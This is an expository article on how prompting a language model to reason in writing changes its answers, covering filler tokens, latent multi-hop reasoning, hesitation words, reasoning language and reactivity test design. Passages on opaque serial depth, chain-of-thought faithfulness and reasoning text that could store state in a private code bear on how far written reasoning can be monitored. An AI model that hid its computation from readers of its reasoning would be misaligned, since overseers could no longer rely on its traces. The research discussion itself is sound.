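Asking a model to write out its steps, or to perform particular mental operations, changes the text it writes before its answer. This text becomes part of the input from which the model computes the answer, so the request can change the answer without changing the model.

### The feedback loop

Each new token depends on the text so far, so the first few words of the reasoning can affect all the rest. A response that opens with "The rule here is" will probably continue differently from one that opens with "This is a lot like". When the model gives its answer, it is continuing a text that has already taken one approach to the problem.

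The probability of an answer is an average over all the reasoning the model might write:

p(y|x) = Σ_r p(r|x) p(y|x, r)

Here x is the question and any instructions, r is one possible piece of written reasoning, and y is the answer. The term p(r|x) is the probability that the model writes r, and p(y|x, r) is the probability that it answers y after writing r.

Suppose a model must classify a new case as A or B. When it answers directly, it picks A with probability 0.70. When it thinks aloud, it first frames the problem either as applying a rule (probability 0.6) or as finding a resemblance to earlier cases (probability 0.4). It then picks A with probability 0.3 after the rule framing and 0.8 after the resemblance framing, so the overall probability of A is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.50. Thinking aloud lowers the probability of A by 20 percentage points without changing the model's parameters.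 The two probabilities can differ because the written reasoning becomes part of the input from which the model produces its answer.

An instruction can make A more or less likely. If "state the rule that applies" raised the probability of the rule framing to 0.9, the probability of A would fall to 0.35. If "say which earlier case this resembles" raised the probability of the resemblance framing to 0.9, the probability of A would rise to 0.75. These figures assume that the instructions affect only the framing, but real instructions could also affect how the model answers afterwards. If the model's answer did not depend on the text it had written, it would pick A equally often after either framing.

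### What writing adds

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, an operation called attention lets each token's hidden state draw on the hidden states of earlier tokens at the layer below. Information moves forwards through the text and upwards through the layers. In a standard transformer, it can return from the last layer to the first only when the software turns the final hidden state into a token and feeds that token back in as input. Each written token therefore allows another full pass through the layers, which can build on the result of the previous one.

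Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, estimated how much a model can do between tokens. They looked for the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, that does not pass through anything a person can read. Operations that can run in parallel count as one. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the chain has at most 11,662 operations at the maximum text length, and doubling that length adds only 20. This is an upper limit, and each layer uses many operations, so the number of steps in the everyday sense is probably far smaller.

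Complexity theory, which studies what computers can do with limited resources, gives a more general version of this limit. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results imply that transformers that answer without writing out their reasoning can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit of fixed depth can solve these problems for inputs of any length, as long as it has more components working in parallel for longer inputs. Checking whether two points in a network are connected is probably outside this class.

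In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that intermediate tokens lift this limit, and that the gain depends on how many tokens the model writes. The gain is small if the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can do any task that requires one reading of the input and a fixed amount of memory. With no limit on the number, it can imitate any computer program. In the proofs, the transformer typically uses the tokens to record the state of the machine it is imitating. The proofs show what a suitably built transformer could do, which may be more than trained models learn to do.

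Writing also lets a model adjust the amount of work to the problem. A single pass always has the same number of layers, so it cannot continue a search for as long as the problem requires. A model that writes can record its progress and continue from there, as Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning*.

### What a token leaves out

A token carries much less information than the hidden state that produced it. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives the maximum for n tokens as n × log₂ V bits, where V is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 128,000, that is about 17 bits per token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) gives 40,960 bits for a hidden state of 2,560 numbers stored at 16 bits each. Both figures are upper limits, because a model does not use every possible hidden state and a predictable token carries very little information. A token with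 a probability of 0.9 carries only about 0.15 bits.

*The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out that selecting a token discards whatever else the final hidden state represented, such as a near tie between two next steps. In the example above, a model that gave the rule framing a probability of 0.6 could write the same opening words as one that gave it 0.99, and those words would not show that the first model had nearly taken another approach.

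A model can also pass information forward without putting it into words. The software usually stores results from each layer for every earlier token in a key-value cache, and the model uses them through attention when it processes later tokens. The hidden states behind the word "rule" might also represent a resemblance to earlier cases, and the model could use that information later even though the text never mentions it. But the information can move only to later tokens and higher layers, so this channel does not extend the sequence of steps as a new token does.

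### Meaningless tokens

If a model can use earlier hidden states when producing later tokens, even meaningless tokens might help by giving it more hidden states to work with. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by replacing written reasoning with filler tokens (rows of dots). An improvement would have suggested that the model was doing useful work that didn't appear in its text, but they found none. Jacob Pfau and colleagues then showed, in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), that a small transformer could learn to use the dots, though only with special training. The task was to determine whether any three items in a list add up to zero, and a model can check many combinations at once.

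Larger models have since been found to benefit from filler without such training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer competition mathematics problems immediately, with or without filler after the problem. Filler consisting of the numbers from 1 to 300 raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45 to 51 per cent. Dots, placeholder Latin and five copies of the problem all worked about as well. With up to 12,000 tokens of actual reasoning, the same model solved 90.6 per cent, so the gain from filler was only about an eighth of the gain from reasoning.

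The benefit also varies between models. Filler did not reliably help GPT-4.1. On generated arithmetic problems, the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53 to 32 per cent with filler, but rose to 68 per cent when the prompt instead repeated the problem ten times. Greenblatt had to use a makeshift method to stop Gemini from reasoning in words, which may have affected these results.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined the internal workings of two large Chinese models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On short chains of equations, such as finding 3d − 79 when b = 51 and d = 2b − 21, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31 to 61 per cent and Kimi's from 18 to 36 per cent. Filler placed before the question did not help, which makes sense, because tokens cannot use text that comes after them.

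The hidden states were read with the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from any layer into the tokens the model would be most likely to output if that state came from the last layer. When DeepSeek had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the two numbers still appeared but the sum was missing.

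Brauer and colleagues also copied the stored states of 100 filler dots from one addition problem into another. The first problem's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second problem, and the model gave that answer 13 per cent of the time. The content of these states therefore affects the model's answer but rarely determines it.

On the equations, the intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same layer order as when the model answered without filler. But when the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler therefore seems to spread an ordinary single pass over more positions. This fits a proof in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), also by Merrill and Sabharwal, that blank tokens let a transformer solve every problem in TC⁰ but none outside it, since they add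 room for parallel work but no sequential steps.

### How much a model can do in a single pass

Some questions require a model to find one fact before it can look up another. To answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", a model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt had models answer such questions without writing any steps. Gemini 3 Pro answered 46 per cent of two-step questions and 18 per cent of three-step ones, or 60 and 34 per cent with filler. GPT-4, released in 2023, answered under 10 per cent of two-step questions. Every model in the study was at or near chance on four-step questions, though newer models may do better.

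Recalling the facts from training seems to be a large part of what makes the original questions hard. When the prompt included tables of the relevant facts, Claude Opus 4.5 handled two and three steps perfectly and four steps more than 75 per cent of the time, provided the prompt repeated the problem. How a model learned the facts matters too. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models trained on invented facts could not combine two of them without writing out their reasoning, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

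In *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) had models indicate their answer to a problem by choosing which language to reply in. For example, a model might have to answer an unrelated question in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller. The model has to solve the comparison before writing its first word. GPT-4.5 did best of the 18 models, choosing the correct language about 75 per cent of the time.

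The correct language was never English, so a model could have scored well by always switching. In a smaller test with English as the correct choice, models averaged 86.5 per cent, which Hagendorff and Fabi took as evidence against such shortcuts. But a model that always replied in English would get full marks on the smaller test, so its results are informative only for models that also did well on the original test. Hagendorff and Fabi acknowledged that they could not reliably tell when a model was using a rule of thumb.

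### Does putting reasoning into words impose a structure on it?

The way written reasoning works suggests an argument that verbalising imposes structure on a model's thinking:

1. The model computes its answer from an input that includes its own text.
2. That text has to be sequential, and it follows habits of writing that the model learned in training.
3. A think-aloud protocol therefore makes some lines of reasoning more likely than others.
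4. Following a different line of reasoning changes the answer.

A model's written reasoning is part of its input, but the model can make little use of it. It may reach an answer before it starts writing, or have several ways of reaching the same answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of √144, which a model might retrieve from memory, calculate and match to similar problems, all at the same time. Removing the calculation from the text would then leave the answer unchanged. They accept that models may depend more on their text in complex tasks, and recommend judging this task by task. A later section describes experiments that test this dependence directly by editing the text.

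There is good evidence that what people commonly write affects what models produce. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent when it was 29, presumably because people write 30 more often. It also decoded 51 per cent of simple ciphers when the message was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words. Models may similarly be less likely to produce a line of reasoning that people seldom write down, even when it is sound.

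Writing in sequence constrains reasoning less than it seems to, because the text can describe two approaches, compare them and return to the one first rejected. Barez and colleagues argue that a single narrative can capture at most one of the many computations that a transformer carries out in parallel. Their evidence comes mostly from small models and concerns what the text leaves out. A computation missing from the text can still affect the answer through the hidden states, so writing out one line of reasoning does not necessarily restrict the model to it.

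A protocol can select among lines of reasoning only if the model might have taken more than one. For example, the fixed version of cognitive prompting requires variables and equations, but this makes almost no difference to the method if the model would have written equations 99 per cent of the time anyway. Even a change of method may not change the answer, as with the two ways of multiplying 24 by 36. In the example of categories A and B, the two framings favour different answers, so the choice of framing can affect the answer.

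Choices between gambles show how hard it is to interpret a change in the answer. Ku and colleagues report that models which reason in writing almost always choose the gamble with the highest expected value, the average payoff over many plays. Without written reasoning, they choose erratically and sometimes ignore the probabilities. Writing may have imposed a textbook method on the choice, or it may have helped the models use an existing ability to calculate expected values. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between competence, what someone can do, and performance, what they do on a particular occasion.

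The idea that writing releases an ability the model already has fits cases where the model can occasionally reach the correct answer without writing. It fits less well when the answer depends on a long chain of facts. A model may know every fact in the chain and still be unable to connect them in one pass, so writing supplies the connections as well as drawing on what the model knows. The idea also doesn't easily explain why a protocol sometimes makes a model less accurate, as Li and colleagues' guidance did with weaker models.

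Hagendorff and Fabi describe reasoning models as trained to spread a solution over many tokens instead of making large leaps internally. A model that learned to solve problems this way may have no established unwritten method for writing to distort. Forcing it to answer at once removes part of its method, so a better baseline for studying reactivity is the reasoning it writes without special instructions. Adding a think-aloud protocol can still change that reasoning.

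Putting reasoning into words changes a model's answer when the model uses the text it writes, the think-aloud protocol leads it to reason in a way it usually would not, and that reasoning produces a different answer.

### Written reasoning as stored state

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) propose treating written reasoning as the stored state of a computation, meaning the information needed to continue it. They compare a model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard but whose memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write whatever they needed to continue, so the notes might leave out most of their calculations and might include abbreviations that only they understood.

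In their notation, S_k is the text after k steps, M is the model, and ⊕ means adding a token to the end:

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

The text so far, S_k, determines what the model computes next. The key-value cache adds no information, because the model could recompute its contents from the text. This is consistent with the results on filler tokens, where the model writes dots instead of reasoning. The question and the dots together determine the hidden states, but a reader can't tell from the dots what those states contain.

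Levy and colleagues illustrate the difference between a state and an explanation with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each number from the earlier ones: 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. The program needs the list "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" to get to 42, but few people would call that list an explanation of how it did so. Another program could calculate two numbers at a time and write down only the second. A third could add 10 to every number it wrote and subtract 10 when reading it back, so that its list began 11, 11, 12, 15. All three would get the right answer, but anyone who took the third list at face value would misread it.

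*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) offers some support for this view. Models trained on reasoning that contained only the intermediate results performed even better than models trained on the full text. The connecting words were apparently unnecessary for these tasks, which included multiplication. But these models were trained on the shortened text, so the result does not show that other models ignore the connecting words.

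The private code is the most speculative part of the proposal. Models learn to write from human text, in which a number usually means what it appears to mean, and inventing a code would take extra work. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that this could make models more likely to write text that reflects their computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly judge that, in reasoning models, learning from human text still shapes written reasoning more than reinforcement learning does, but they warn that this may change if developers greatly expand reinforcement learning. Text can also store state and still be readable. For example, "24 × 6 = 144" stores a result in a form the reader can understand.

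### What each view predicts

These accounts predict different results when experimenters give a model different protocols, alter an intermediate result in its text, or replace its reasoning with filler. More than one account may be right, depending on the model and the task.

| View | Different protocols | An altered result in the text | Filler instead of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing selects a line of reasoning | Answers shift in different directions, sometimes for the worse | The answer changes if the new result favours another line | Answers move back towards the direct ones |
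| Writing releases an existing ability | Answers mostly shift towards the correct one | The answer may survive if the model can recover the right value | Most of the gain disappears, unless extra computation was enough |
| The text is stored state | Answers change when the protocol changes what the text stores | The answer changes if the model still needs the result | The gain disappears on long sequential problems |
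| Extra tokens only provide more computation | Little difference at equal length | No change | The gain remains |
| The model ignores its text | The wording changes but the answers do not | No change | No change |
| Writing is part of a reasoning model's trained method | Little change unless the protocol displaces the usual reasoning | The answer changes unless the model notices the error | Accuracy falls sharply on hard problems |

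If writing out its reasoning makes a model more accurate, the writing could be selecting a line of reasoning or releasing an ability. Questions with no correct answer are better for distinguishing these explanations. If one protocol moves a model towards answer A on such a question and another moves it towards answer B, the difference is hard to describe as releasing an ability.

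## How models sound when asked to think aloud

Prompting and training a model to think aloud also affect how its reasoning reads. The text may be fluent or halting, confident or full of second thoughts, whether or not the answer is right. Researchers have compared it with transcripts of people thinking aloud and traced some of its patterns to particular stages of training.

### Imitating a student

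Chemistry students thinking aloud as they work with a tutoring program say things like "Two atoms" and "Let's get the second hint". Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, tested whether a language model would produce similar remarks. They used 630 utterances from 10 students who were calculating how much of each substance a reaction uses and produces. For each utterance, GPT-4.1 received the student's previous remark and an instruction to act as a novice and write the next one. A longer prompt also included the problem, the student's earlier entries, the part of the screen the student was using and the tutor's feedback.

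They measured resemblance by turning each remark into a list of numbers representing its meaning and computing the cosine similarity between lists. This is 1 for identical meanings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity between the model's remarks and the students' real ones was 0.16 with the short context and 0.19 with the extended one. The model's remarks were also much longer than the students'. After "Two atoms", the model began "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and went on to solve the whole problem.

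The low similarity is hard to interpret because Borchers and colleagues did not report how closely two students' remarks at the same step would match. Comparing the remarks with the preceding context is more informative. The model's remarks resembled that context more than the students' did, by 0.22 with the short context and by 0.44 with the extended one. Students often moved on to something new. Part of the larger gap may arise simply because a long reply that restates the problem will resemble a context that contains it, regardless of how good the reasoning is.

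GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students' performance. On average, it put the chance that a student's next step would be correct at 69 per cent, or 83 per cent with the extended context, but the students got about 36 per cent of steps right. Its estimates were barely better than chance at separating the steps students got right from those they got wrong. A smaller open model, WizardLM-2-7B, produced similar results on both tasks.

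In this experiment, GPT-4.1 was imitating a novice, not reporting on its own work, and the prompt did not describe how novices think. The results are a reason for caution when using a model as a simulated student, but they don't show whether a model's reasoning on its own problems is accurate. A chemistry teacher improvising a beginner's thoughts might also make the beginner sound too fluent. Borchers and colleagues make the same comparison, citing the "expert blind spot" that leads experts to overlook what beginners don't know.

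### People and models on the same problems

Li and colleagues, who also built the reasoning guidance described earlier, compared people and models that were solving problems for themselves. The current version of their paper covers 1,346 spoken transcripts from 236 people and 450 traces from 15 reasoning models, on 30 problems that require no special knowledge. Ten were story problems involving calculation, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended case analyses. The researchers told only the people to think aloud, since the models write out their reasoning anyway. GPT-4.1 scored each trace from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present) on the 28 elements of reasoning.

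One problem describes a friend who is attentive in person but takes a day or two to answer texts. A participant said that "timely texting is important to me" and wondered whether the friendship was meeting their emotional needs. Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, also identified a mismatch in communication styles, but treated it as someone else's situation, one "the user described". It used 744 words, compared with the participant's 285.

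Models usually wrote more than people said, with a median of 475 words against 326. Even adjusted for length, 25 of the 28 elements scored higher in the models' traces. Two scored clearly higher in people's: awareness of their circumstances, including other people, and awareness of their own knowledge and abilities.

The table shows how some of the scores differed between right and wrong answers.

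| Element | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Checking a step | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

When people got a problem wrong, their reasoning was usually much less coherent, and some said they were bad at this type of problem. The models' reasoning was almost as coherent when they got a problem wrong as when they got it right, but it contained much less checking. Problem type may account for some of this, because the table pools all the problems and models checked their steps far less on case analyses than on story problems. People checked only slightly less on case analyses.

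Li and colleagues also found that models tend to start building a solution before working out what the problem involves. In their larger collection of model traces, which has no human counterpart, the most common opening was step-by-step inference towards an answer, found in 36 per cent of traces on algorithmic problems and 45 per cent on diagnosis problems. The sequences most strongly associated with success began with picking out the relevant information, which is how people usually began on the diagnosis problems and case analyses given to both people and models. On the case analyses, however, this step also came near the start of the models' typical sequence, so models and people do not differ in this way on every kind of problem.

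Another weakness of the coherence comparison is that it sets speech against text. Ericsson and Simon noted that people leave well-practised steps unsaid, which would lower their scores on many elements. Speech also contains fragments and unfinished sentences that look worse in a transcript than they sounded. But people who got the answer right were also speaking, and they scored 1.81 for coherence, so speech alone cannot explain the low score of those who got it wrong.

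The other weakness, which could explain more, is the use of GPT-4.1 as annotator. As in the tests of guidance, GPT-4.1 also judged the answers, and compared the open-ended ones with answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A rambling answer would probably lose to a polished one, so GPT-4.1 may have marked some of the human traces wrong because they were incoherent.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, found a case in which a model's labels got a trend backwards. To test whether reinforcement learning had made a model revise its steps more often, they had a panel of experts label 60 sentences from before and after training. In the experts' labels, the share of revisions rose from 1.3 to 15.9 per cent. One model's labels for the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0 to 12.9 per cent, while another's showed a rise close to the experts'. Li and colleagues refined their annotation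 instructions against human labels, but on transcripts from 18 people, so it is less clear how well the instructions work on text written by models. The large difference in coherence between right and wrong human answers is probably real to some degree, but its size depends on a single model's judgement.

### Where the style comes from

Borchers and colleagues attribute the fluency of their simulated students mainly to training data. Textbook solutions and published proofs leave out the false starts, and a model trained on them learns to write the same way. Frustration and losing track of things also break up people's speech, but a model has no frustration to express and no comparable limit on its working memory. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. One test would be to train a model on novices' transcripts and see whether its remarks became more like the novices'.

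Many reasoning models sound hesitant, which training on expert solutions does not explain. Their traces are full of words such as "wait" and "hmm", often at the start of a sentence that reconsiders a step. These words became several times more frequent when DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning, and some researchers described an "aha moment" in which the model learned to re-examine its work.

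Kou and colleagues traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of general text, and sometimes add a "mid-training" stage on more selective data. They may then fine-tune the model on reasoning traces, often written by other models, apply reinforcement learning, or do both in either order. The table gives the results for three of these routes. A model counts as using "wait" if it writes the word at least once in 20,000 tokens.

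| Training | Models that used "wait" afterwards | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only, on a model that did not use it | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, on a model that did not use it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already used it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 models in the first row improved by a median of 42.9 percentage points on mathematics problems without the word "wait". One of them reached 91.4 per cent while writing it four times in almost 2.4 million tokens. In the OLMo-3 family, the word was nearly absent after general training and appeared about four times per 1,000 tokens after mid-training on data that included reasoning traces. The habit also varies with the training examples. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which was fine-tuned on traces, rarely writes "wait" but often starts sentences with "but" or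 "perhaps".

The reasoning in such examples may not record how anyone reached the answer. In ThinkPatterns-21k, GPT-4o added it to existing responses. Kou and colleagues scripted hesitation more directly by training a small model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait". The model then used the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it did not use the word once in three million tokens, yet its accuracy had risen from 41.0 to 77.6 per cent, so the improvement evidently did not require the hesitation it had learned. Many early responses had reached the length limit and earned no reward, which favoured shorter responses, but the word also disappeared when Kou and colleagues raised the limit.

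With other methods, reinforcement learning has the opposite effect. One version of OLMo-3 went from using "wait" 5 times per 1,000 tokens to almost 13, and wrote it 36 times in a single solution. When Kou and colleagues applied their own method to the same starting model, the word became slightly less common. They have not established which differences between the methods matter, and all their experiments used English mathematics problems and models of at most 32 billion parameters. The rewards in these experiments depended on the final answer, and such rewards can make a word more common or eliminate it without anyone judging whether it reflects doubt.

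### Reasoning in a prescribed language

A user who wants to follow a model's reasoning may ask for it in their own language. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested six reasoning models on mathematics and science questions in 11 languages and found that the models often reasoned in a language other than the one requested. On AIME problems, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on traces from DeepSeek's R1 used the requested language only 46 per cent of the time. It almost always used English when told to reason in French, and mostly Chinese when told to reason in Japanese.

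Qi and colleagues then began the model's reasoning with a sentence in the requested language, saying that it would think in that language. The model now used that language 98 per cent of the time, but its accuracy fell from 26 to 17 per cent. All six models lost accuracy on the harder questions. On school word problems the losses were mostly smaller, and the 32-billion-parameter model gained slightly. Further training on as few as 100 examples in a language made a smaller model more likely to use it, but did not remove the loss of accuracy.

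These models learned to reason mostly in English and Chinese, so asking them to reason in Thai or Swahili takes away part of the method they were trained to use. This is a form of reactivity, and it means a user may have to choose between a more accurate answer and reasoning they can read.

In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) asked four models open-ended questions, which have no correct answer. They used a similar opening sentence to make the models think in one of 15 languages, but had them give the final answer in English. Each model answered every question 15 times, and another model judged how many of the 15 answers were really different from one another.

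For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, thinking in English gave about 4.3 different answers out of 15. The other languages gave 5.4 on average, Hebrew gave 6.2, and using a different language each time gave 6.6. Across the four models, switching away from English raised the share of distinct answers by 5.3 to 7.7 percentage points on average, while judged quality fell by one or two points out of 100. Languages whose hidden states differed most from those for English tended to give the most varied answers (r = 0.72 to 0.88, depending on the model).

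This shows that the language of the reasoning can affect an answer given in English, even on questions with no correct answer, so the language does more than release an ability. It does not show that each language leads to its own line of thought. Models have seen less text in some languages than in others, and their reasoning in an unfamiliar one may simply be less predictable. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, also made the answers more varied. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether a given language shifts the answers in a consistent direction.

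### What fluency and hesitation can tell a reader

*TrigReason* (2026) describes a system that pairs a small reasoning model with a large one and uses a list of hesitation phrases to detect when the small one is stuck. The phrases came from 960 traces by two small models. A list like this may not work on other models, because a model's use of such words depends heavily on its training.

Kou and colleagues measured how well "wait" signals an error. They gave a version of OLMo-3 the start of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic mistake added, and checked whether the model wrote "wait" in the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it did so after 47 per cent of the starts with a mistake and 20 per cent of the correct ones. Afterwards, the figures were 74 per cent and 25 per cent. The word had become a better signal of mistakes, although it also appeared more often after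 correct starts.

Suppose one step in ten contains a mistake. Out of 1,000 steps, the trained model would write "wait" after 74 of the 100 faulty ones and about 229 of the 900 sound ones, so only about a quarter of the steps followed by "wait" would be faulty. Seeing the word gives a reader some reason to check the previous step, but not to assume it is wrong. Only 26 of the 697 steps without "wait" would be faulty, so in this example its absence is more reassuring. That holds only for a model that uses the word this way, and only for mistakes like the ones in the test.

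A model can sound hesitant even after it has settled on an answer, so hesitation is not a reliable sign that it is still deciding. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compared the text three models wrote before and after they settled on an answer, and found that sentences opening with "wait" or "but" were common in both.

Words like "wait" can be connected to what a model computes next, even if the model picked up the habit of using them from its training examples. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found features in a model's hidden states that made "wait" more or less likely. When they altered these features, the reasoning that followed changed too. Depending on the feature, the model might start again, recall something it knew, express uncertainty or double-check a result.

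Fluency is weaker evidence than hesitation of whether an answer is right. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the models were nearly as coherent when wrong as when right, so smooth prose gives little reason to trust an answer. The content of a check is more useful than its tone. If a model writes "wait", redoes a multiplication and gets a different product, a reader can work out which product is right. But the reader can't tell from the wording whether the answer depended on that correction.

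## Tasks where putting thoughts into words changes the answer

Psychologists who test for reactivity usually compare different groups of people, because a person's first attempt at a problem affects the second. An earlier attempt doesn't affect a model's answer unless it is included in the input, so researchers can give one model the same questions under every condition and compare its answers to each question.

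### The design of a reactivity test

A full test has five conditions.

| Condition | What the model writes before its answer | What the condition helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Silent answering | Nothing | The baseline |
| Filler | Irrelevant text as long as the reasoning, such as a poem | Effects of extra tokens and of distance from the question |
| Free thinking aloud | Whatever reasoning it produces | Effects of putting reasoning into words |
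| Request to explain | Reasons for its choice | Effects of having to justify an answer |
| Fixed stages | Prescribed operations in a set order | Effects of the prescribed method |

Suppose a model's accuracy is 80 per cent when it answers without thinking aloud and 70 per cent when it thinks aloud freely. If accuracy also falls to 70 per cent when the model recites a poem of the same length instead, the extra text is a more likely cause than the reasoning. To match the lengths, the experimenter collects the reasoning first and then cuts the poem to fit.

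Each condition also needs several wordings. "Think out loud" and "say what is on your mind" mean the same thing. If a model's answers differ as much between those two prompts as between either prompt and the condition without thinking aloud, that second difference may have nothing to do with thinking aloud. The order of answer and explanation also matters, because a model that answers first cannot have used the explanation, although the request for one may still have affected the answer.

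Reasoning models make it harder to set a baseline without reasoning, because they write a chain of thought unprompted. Some have a switch that turns it off and leaves the parameters unchanged. With others, researchers insert an empty block where the reasoning would go, a format that may never have appeared in the models' training. None of the studies below includes all five conditions, and most compare answering without written reasoning to only one kind of reasoning.

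In *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task*, Ali and Peebles (2013) asked 60 students to interpret six line graphs each. One group studied each graph in silence and then reported what they had understood. The other three groups thought aloud: one with the experimenter present, one alone, and one with a summary at the end. The silent students interpreted more graphs correctly than any of the talking groups. The three talking groups did about equally badly, so neither the experimenter's presence nor the chance to sum up explains the difference. Ericsson and Simon's theory predicted that thinking aloud would do no harm here, since the graphs stayed in view and nobody had to justify anything. But each group had only 15 students, and the average effect in the Fox meta-analysis was close to zero.

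### Answers can move without changing the score

Suppose a model answers 100 questions silently and then again while thinking aloud. If 15 answers change from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 30 answers have changed.

In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) tested nine models with thinking switched on and off, using 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas" or "write exactly 100 words". Tencent's Hunyuan-7B satisfied 63.4 per cent of the prompts with thinking on and the same percentage with it off. Yet its result changed on 23.5 per cent of the prompts, with about half of those changing from pass to fail and half from fail to pass.

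Some answers would change between runs even if the model never put its thoughts into words. If a model has an 85 per cent chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt, one of two silent runs will be right and the other wrong on about 26 questions in 100 (2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255). An experimenter should therefore run the silent condition at least twice and check whether verbal reasoning produces more changes than occur between the silent runs. Senthil Kumar removed this randomness by always taking the model's most probable token, but even a trivial change to the input can change the answer when two tokens are almost equally probable, so testing a second wording of the silent prompt would still have been useful.

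The changes follow a pattern, which suggests they are more than noise. With thinking on, the five Qwen3 models did 5.3 percentage points better on instructions that require counting or coordination across the whole response, but 8.5 points worse on instructions that depend on exact local form, where one stray comma means failure. Senthil Kumar drew up these categories after seeing the Qwen3 results, but all four Hunyuan models then showed the same split. Longer answers explain much of the loss, since they offer more chances for a mistake. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss shrank to about 2 points.

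### Verbal overshadowing in people

In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Some viewers then described the robber in writing, while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who had described the robber were 25 per cent worse at picking him out of a lineup. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler called this verbal overshadowing and proposed that describing a face draws attention to features that are easy to put into words and away from those that are harder to describe. "Brown hair, thin face" may fit everyone in the lineup, while the details that distinguish the robber are hard to name.

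Later experiments found weaker effects, so 31 laboratories repeated the study together (Association for Psychological Science, *First-of-Its-Kind Registered Replication Report Examines Verbal Overshadowing Effect*). In *Registered Replication Report* (2014), people who described the robber straight after the video, 20 minutes before the lineup, were 4 per cent less likely to identify him than people who listed states. In a second round, 22 of the laboratories moved the description to 20 minutes after the video, just before the lineup, and the difference grew to 16 per cent. Verbal overshadowing is therefore real, but it is smaller than it first seemed and depends heavily on timing.

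One explanation is that people mention more of a face's distinctive details when they describe it from fresh memory, while after a delay they write a more generic description, and relying on it doesn't help them choose between similar faces. Describing a face can also improve recognition. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* (Weatherford, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people described some faces as soon as they disappeared and counted backwards after seeing others. They later recognised the faces they had described better.

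People can make fewer correct identifications even when their memory is no worse. Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues (2022), in *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, tested 1,000 younger and 1,000 older adults, and left the culprit out of half the lineups. Describing the culprit reduced correct identifications in both age groups. The describers could still tell guilty from innocent faces about as well as those who gave no description, but they were more reluctant to choose anyone. An earlier experiment with the same timing found that describing the culprit did make people worse at telling the faces apart, so the cause remains unsettled.

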